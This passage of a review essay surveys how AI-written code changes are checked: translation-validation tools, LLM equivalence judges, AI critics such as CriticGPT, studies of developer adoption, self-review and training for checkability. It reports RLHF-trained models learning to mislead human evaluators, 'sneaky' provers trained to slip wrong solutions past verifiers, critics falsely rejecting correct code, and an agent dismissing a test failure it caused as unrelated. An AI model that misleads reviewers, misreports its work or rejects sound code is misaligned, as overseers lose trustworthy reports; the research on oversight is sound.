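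In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) cover loops of any length, not just up to a fixed bound. Their tool, R2C2, compiles the C and Rust versions to LLVM's intermediate representation, so that both are in the same language. It then matches data in the two versions by the values the data represents. For example, a C array and a Rust vector have different memory layouts, but both can represent the list 1, 2, 3. An AI agent writes a proof of refinement in the proof tool Rocq (formerly Coq), and Rocq checks it.

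R2C2 proved 486 of 519 ports equivalent to the original programs and reported counterexamples for 26. It failed on the other seven, which used unsupported features. The programs averaged only 13 lines, and the average check took 23 minutes and cost $2.91. For two functions from a 312-line image library, the agent needed 12.6 and 7.0 hours. The proofs depend on descriptions of 25 C and 49 Rust library functions, and on restrictions the researchers placed on each program's inputs.

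Only three of the 26 counterexamples were genuine. In one, the C program stored the length of a text in a 32-bit integer. For a text of 2<sup>32</sup> + 3 characters, it processed only the first three, while the Rust version crashed. Most of the false alarms involved signed overflow, which is undefined in C. The compiler had sometimes turned it into ordinary wrap-around arithmetic, and the tool then required the Rust version to match.

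*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* applies a similar method to compiler transformations and reports even fewer undecided cases. In its system, a model tries to prove the transformation correct and, in a parallel attempt, looks for a counterexample. Lean checks the outcome in either case.

| System | Code checked | Proved or passed | Refuted or flagged | Undecided |
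|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taneja and colleagues | 149 vectorised loops | 57 (38%) | 61 (41%) | 31 (21%) |
| Dasu and colleagues | 115 eBPF ports, after revision | 109 (95%) | 0 | 6 (5%), three of them partly proved |
| *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* | 148 compiler transformations, half of them invalid | 74 (50%) | 73 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| R2C2, by Kim and colleagues | 519 ports to Rust | 486 (94%) | 26 (5%) | 7 (1%) |
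| VERT, an earlier bounded checker | The same 519 ports | 158 (30%) | 132 (25%) | 229 (44%) |
| RustAssure | The same 519 ports | 147 (28%) | 74 (14%) | 298 (57%) |

The last three rows are the fairest comparison because Kim and colleagues ran all three tools on the same ports. Most of R2C2's advantage comes from settling cases the others left undecided. It also avoids many false alarms. VERT reported false counterexamples for 120 ports that R2C2 proved correct. In 65 cases, VERT had used invalid inputs, such as a list length that did not match the list.

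### When the validator is a language model

*MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge directly whether two functions are equivalent. Several model calls examine different aspects of the functions, such as control flow, library use and error handling. A coding agent then writes and runs tests, and another agent gives the verdict. The system works for many programming languages because it needs no formal description of any of them.

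The researchers tried it on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now well out of date. The method gave a verdict on 99.2% of the pairs, compared with 71.6% for earlier methods, most of which run tests. When both gave a verdict, the verdicts matched 72.8% of the time.

Two of the researchers examined a sample of cases where MatchFixAgent and the other methods disagreed, to find out which was right. They took up to five disagreements of each kind from every project and left out 14 that would have been unfair to the other methods, which left 145. They judged the cases independently, then discussed those they had judged differently. They sided with MatchFixAgent in 88 cases (60.7%). The rate varied from 84.1% on one group of projects to 12.5% on another group of more complex projects. More than half of MatchFixAgent's 57 errors were hallucinations, in which the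 model made a false claim about the code.

Verdicts were much more reliable when the two methods agreed. The researchers examined 110 such pairs, and both methods were right about 106 of them. If these samples were representative, MatchFixAgent would be right about 87% of the time (0.728 × 0.964 + 0.272 × 0.607) and the earlier methods about 81%. These estimates are rough, because the samples overrepresent small projects and the judges were evaluating their own system.

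A 99.2% verdict rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The solver-based tools left more cases undecided partly because they need a proof or a counterexample to reach a verdict, whereas a language model can always produce one without either.

MatchFixAgent's negative verdicts can still be easy to verify. One Go program counted the characters in a text, but its Rust port counted bytes. MatchFixAgent wrote a test that anyone can run, using an emoji, which is one character but four bytes. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the program could receive such text. In seven of the errors, the model had found a real difference on an input that the program would never receive. An "equivalent" verdict gives the reviewer no such example to check.

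### Most changes should alter behaviour

The main objection to all these methods is that equivalence is the wrong test for most changes, because a bug fix or a new feature should make the program behave differently. Strichman and Godlin recognised in their original proposal that the user has to say whether each counterexample shows a bug or an intended change, and that one edit can produce an enormous number of counterexamples. They suggested letting users describe the permitted changes symbolically instead of approving counterexamples one by one.

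One reply is to split the change, so that a machine checks the part that should preserve behaviour and people review the rest. The agent could have made the midpoint change in two steps:

```
Step 1:  mid = ((long long)lo + hi) / 2;
Step 2:  mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
```

Step 1 does the addition in a larger type, which fixes the overflow and refines the old line for every pair of integers. All the problems with rounding and subtraction come from step 2, so a reviewer who saw the two steps separately would have good reason to accept only the first.

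However, someone has to think of a useful split, and an agent that rates its whole change as safe may not look for one. There is also little evidence that splitting helps people catch bugs. In an experiment by Di Biase and colleagues, reviewers of a split change made fewer false reports but did not find more bugs. Those reviewers still had to check both parts themselves, whereas an automatic proof for one part would let reviewers spend their time on the other.

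Another reply is to prove equivalence only under a stated condition, as in the midpoint contract. Dasu and colleagues assume that every call to a kernel helper function succeeds and that uninitialised memory contains zeros. This allows the Rust version to handle errors better than the C version without failing the check. But it also leaves the Rust version's behaviour unverified when a call fails, so the port could handle that case badly and still count as proved. Reviewers should therefore treat the condition as a list of what they still have to examine.

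The most informative reply is to report exactly which inputs changed. For the midpoint change, the description is short:

```
When lo <= hi, the two lines behave differently exactly when
    lo + hi overflows          (the old line was undefined),
or  hi - lo overflows          (the new line is undefined),
or  neither overflows, and
    lo + hi is negative and odd    (the new result is 1 lower).
```

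The first case is the intended fix. The other two can occur only if `lo` is negative, so the reviewer only has to check whether `lo` can ever be negative in the program.

The agent could write this description itself, and the reviewer wouldn't have to trust it. A solver can search for a pair outside the description on which the lines behave differently, and for a pair inside it on which they behave the same. If it finds neither, the description is exact.

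This works well for one line of arithmetic. In a large function with many branches, an exact description might be as long as the code, and loops or unfamiliar library calls could prevent the tool from producing one.

### Do these results help reviewers?

None of the studies in this section measured what share of errors reviewers caught when given equivalence results or solver counterexamples. The researchers who built the tools were also the main judges of their output.

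Related experiments with TiCoder and PICK suggest that counterexamples could help, because people judged concrete examples well and a counterexample is a concrete example that someone can run. But it helps only if the reviewer recognises what it means. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants sometimes missed a defect even when they had output that exposed it. A reviewer who learns that the midpoint of −3 and 0 has changed may also dismiss the result, assuming that negative values never occur.

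False alarms could make this worse. A reviewer who dismissed all 26 of R2C2's counterexamples would have been right 23 times and missed all three incorrect ports. An experiment on reviewers would therefore need both genuine and false counterexamples, to test whether they can tell them apart.

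## AI critics and models trained to be easy to check

AI critics look for faults in a change and can give reviewers something to check even in code that no solver can handle. But a critic can report faults that don't exist, and if it finds none, that doesn't prove the change is correct.

### Why an accusation is easier to check than an assurance

Suppose a critic comments on the midpoint change, "With `lo` = −3 and `hi` = 0, the result changes from −1 to −2." A reviewer can quickly check a counterexample like this, no matter who suggested it. If the critic instead said "This change is safe", the reviewer would have to find a counterexample without help to refute it. A vague warning, such as "This may fail on unusual inputs", is not much better, because it gives the reviewer no specific input to try.

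A critic's failure to flag a change is much weaker evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are defective, and a critic flags 60 of the defective changes and 180 of the 900 good ones. Of the 760 changes it doesn't flag, 40 are defective, or 5.3%, compared with 10% of all changes. The flags can help a team decide what to read first, but the lack of one is a poor reason to merge a change unread.

Some developers deliberately make their critics quieter. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI describe a code reviewer that does this in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). They want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

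value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a comment takes five minutes to check, saves an hour if it is correct, and wastes another ten minutes if it is wrong. It is worth posting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If it would save only four minutes, less than the time needed to check it, it isn't worth posting even when it is certainly correct. A critic tuned this way leaves out comments it is unsure about, including some that point to real bugs. Trębacz and colleagues accept this because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, but they warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

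### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI's best-known experiment with critics used CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They tried their bugs on an existing critic and were asked to use ones that it missed at least once in three attempts.
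2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code, each of which quoted suspicious lines and commented on them.
3. The contractor who had planted the bug rated the critiques. The ratings covered whether a critique found the bug, whether it invented others, and how good it was overall.
4. A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that this model scored highly.

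The planted bugs gave the contractors something specific to look for. They often disagreed about which critique was better when there was no known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

In one example of a useful critique, CriticGPT reviewed a function that was supposed to open files only inside the directory `/safedir`. The function checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, and CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer can confirm this by trying `/safedir2/notes.txt`. The critique also exaggerated some minor issues.

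### People, critics and both together

The human reviewers in the comparison were contractors who helped to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught far more of the planted bugs than they did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. McAleese and colleagues chart the catch rates without printing the values. They attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to the contractors' unfamiliarity with some libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

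The researchers tested people working with CriticGPT by giving contractors its critique as a draft they could edit. This comparison used mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and that an earlier contractor had noticed. People with the draft missed fewer serious problems than people alone, and about as many as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, but more than people alone. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time.

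OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes misjudged code after reading an AI critic's report of a bug that didn't exist.

A critic that flags more possible bugs will catch more real ones but also report more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and scored each by its predicted rating plus a bonus for every passage it flagged, then chose the one with the highest score. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that reported more of both real and false bugs. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than CriticGPT did alone at any setting.

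An overall verdict was less reliable than a list of faults. The researchers also trained models to judge only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

The main comparisons used only code with known bugs, so they can't show how often a critique would lead someone to reject correct code. A smaller experiment came closer to a real decision. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running either. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing effort to find these bugs, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution.

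### An experiment with 29 developers

Professional developers gained less from an AI review in an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small Java and Python programs. Most of the problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it work incorrectly. The 29 developers completed 72 reviews: 24 with no existing review, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a complete review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but told the developers that an AI had written them.

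| Starting point | Average problems reported | Median share of planted problems found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 7.7 | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 57 minutes |

The developers kept most of GPT-4's comments, which explains why they reported more problems, but the additional problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, averaging 2.2 for the planted problems and 1.6 for GPT-4's other findings. The two raters often disagreed by a point, so these averages are rough. The differences in time were not statistically significant and gave no sign that an AI review saved time. Developers' confidence in their reviews hardly changed.

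The AI review also affected where developers looked. Those who started without one commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started with GPT-4's review. GPT-4's review already listed 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers added very few. If they had searched as well as the unaided group, and independently of GPT-4, the combined total would have been about 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50). They seem to have used the AI's list in place of some of their own searching.

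Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers finish their own review before they see the AI's, but they did not test this order. They also caution that 24 reviews per group may be too few to detect some real effects.

### Why the two experiments differ

The quality of the critic explains much of the difference. CriticGPT found far more planted bugs than the contractors, so a contractor who mostly kept its comments was likely to improve. GPT-4's reviews listed fewer than half of the planted problems, no better than the developers did alone. CriticGPT's special training can't be the whole reason, because ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors.

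The experiments also used different code and bugs. CriticGPT reviewed short answers, which leave far fewer places to look for bugs than the programs in the other experiment, some of which had more than 400 lines. The contractors planted severe bugs, whereas many of the problems in the developers' programs concerned style or structure. The team result for CriticGPT also rests on people's ratings of how complete each critique was, while Tufano and colleagues counted specific problems.

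In both experiments, people mostly edited the critic's list and seldom added to it. CriticGPT's users often removed comments, and the developers who received a complete list found nearly everything on it. People who work this way can filter out a critic's false alarms but won't catch many of the problems it misses. The complete reviews contained no false alarms, so they didn't test whether developers would filter them out.

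### Critics that reject correct code

Experiments on more recent models have measured false accusations directly. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen gave five models correct and buggy versions of more than 700 Python functions and asked whether each version met its written requirements. Sometimes they asked only for a yes or no, and sometimes also for an explanation of any "no" and a fix. The models could not run any code.

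These are the results on HumanEval, one of the three sets of problems:

| Model | Catch rate, verdict only | False rejection rate, verdict only | Catch rate with explanation and fix | False rejection rate with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 26.2% | 100% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% | 26.2% | 99.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% | 25.6% | 94.5% | 34.1% |
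| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% | 35.9% | 95.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 57.3% | 93.9% | 84.1% |

Jin and Chen call this tendency to find fault with correct code "over-correction". Asking for an explanation and a fix made it worse in all five models on all three problem sets. Asking for an explanation alone did so consistently only in GPT-4o and Llama. On MBPP, another of the sets, the longer request made Claude stricter but no better at telling good code from bad. Its d′, which measures that ability, was about 1.3 with or without the explanation and fix.

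Suppose Claude reviewed 1,000 functions, 100 of them buggy, and rejected them at the higher rates in the table. It would reject 99 of the buggy ones and 324 of the correct ones, so about three in four rejections would be wrong. All five models are now out of date, and newer ones that can run code should do better. Trębacz and colleagues found that a critic raised fewer false alarms and caught more serious bugs when it could search the whole project and run code than when it saw only the diff.

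The model gave faulty logic as the reason for 48.2% of its wrong rejections, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that nobody had stated. A reviewer could dismiss many of these added requirements by rereading the original ones, but may have to study the whole function to check a vague claim about faulty logic.

Jin and Chen propose using the model's suggested fix to check its claim that the code is faulty. Their filter runs the original and the "fixed" code on the same tests, including additional ones that follow the requirements. If the original passes them all, the tests provide no evidence for the claim. This works only if the tests cover the alleged fault.

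### What developers do with AI comments

By October 2025, OpenAI's AI code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Researchers have tried to measure the value of an AI reviewer's comments by whether developers act on them.

The results depend heavily on what counts as acting on a comment. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined older tools that run through GitHub Actions and checked whether the code later changed as each comment had asked. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers adopted replacement code that a reviewer had written. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted threads that someone had marked as resolved, which doesn't require a code change.

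| Source | What counted as success | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The code changed as the comment asked | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Developers adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code after the comment | 52.7% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8% (Codex) to 72.9% (Copilot) | – |

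The first two rows suggest that AI comments are considerably less useful than human ones, but adoption is an imperfect measure of whether a comment is right. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were wrong, but for another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the critic had found something worth fixing. Developers can also adopt a bad suggestion, and none of these studies planted bugs to see what the critics missed.

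Specific comments seem to be more useful. In the study by Sun and colleagues, developers acted on 6.5% to 19.2% of comments from tools that pointed to particular lines, compared with 0.9% to 4.2% from tools that commented on a whole file. Other differences between the tools could also explain this gap.

Developers often reject an AI critic's comment because the critic lacked relevant information. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved AI comments. In 112, the developer replied that the code was intentional, and in 67 that the comment was wrong. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved.

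False or trivial comments are riskier when another agent acts on them automatically. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* reports a small test by the AI company Imbue. A critic reviewed 15 patches that had passed all their tests and commented on eight, mostly to ask for more tests. A second agent then acted on the comments and broke one of the eight patches. In one of Imbue's examples, the critic had asked only for tests, but the second agent also rewrote how the program rounds numbers. An existing test then failed, and the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated. Allowing the agent to skip comments it wasn't confident about prevented the worst of this damage.

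### When a model reviews its own code

A team may use the same model to write a change and to criticise it. This can work because finding one fault often takes less effort than writing a correct program. But if the model wrongly assumes that `lo` and `hi` are list positions when it writes the midpoint change, it may make the same mistake when it reviews the change.

OpenAI's coding agent and its reviewer share one underlying model. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the agent. Authors change the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. The researchers consider the two rates similar and take this as a sign that the model isn't hiding faults from its own review. However, the rates cover only the comments that the reviewer made, so they wouldn't be affected by a bug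 that the model missed both when writing the code and when reviewing it.

In another test, on known bugs, the reviewer caught a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in the agent's code. Its performance on the agent's code also fell faster when it had less computing effort available. An earlier AI reviewer had reported the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so this test also leaves out any bugs that every reviewer missed.

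There is little evidence from other projects. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent began the review of an agent's code, and in 94% of these the agent was reviewing its own work. Related code changes followed 30.9% of the 928 conversations, compared with 24.5% when agents reviewed human-written code. Those figures have the same gap. The experiment in which models wrote tests for faulty code gives more reason for concern. The models detected fewer faults when the code came from their own conversation than when they saw only the task description.

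### Training for approval and training for checkability

Training can also affect how easily people notice a model's mistakes. Two experiments from 2024 had nearly opposite results.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models that were trained to earn human approval but never told to mislead anyone. People had a few minutes per answer to judge whether the models had answered questions about a text correctly or written correct programs. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers about texts that they accepted rose by 24.1 points.

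Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make solutions easier to check in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and trained two models against each other:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
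3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the process repeats.

Over the rounds of training, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small verifier had taken part in the training. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Training for checkability also limited the helpful prover's accuracy, which rose only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to get the right answer.

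The two experiments used different tasks, so their numbers aren't comparable, but we can still compare their rewards. Wen and colleagues' models could earn approval with a wrong answer, whereas the researchers training the helpful prover knew the right answers and rewarded only correct solutions.

In more recent work at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues distinguish the verifier used in training from the critic that people see. They argue that the verifier should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, while the critic should raise few false alarms. They also warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy a verifier may learn overly cautious or stylised habits that make its code harder to review. They don't report whether people judge the resulting code more accurately.

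Applying the prover-verifier method to code would require a reliable way to decide which programs are correct during training. Tests are the obvious choice, but when a wrong program passes them, training would reward the model for making that program look correct.
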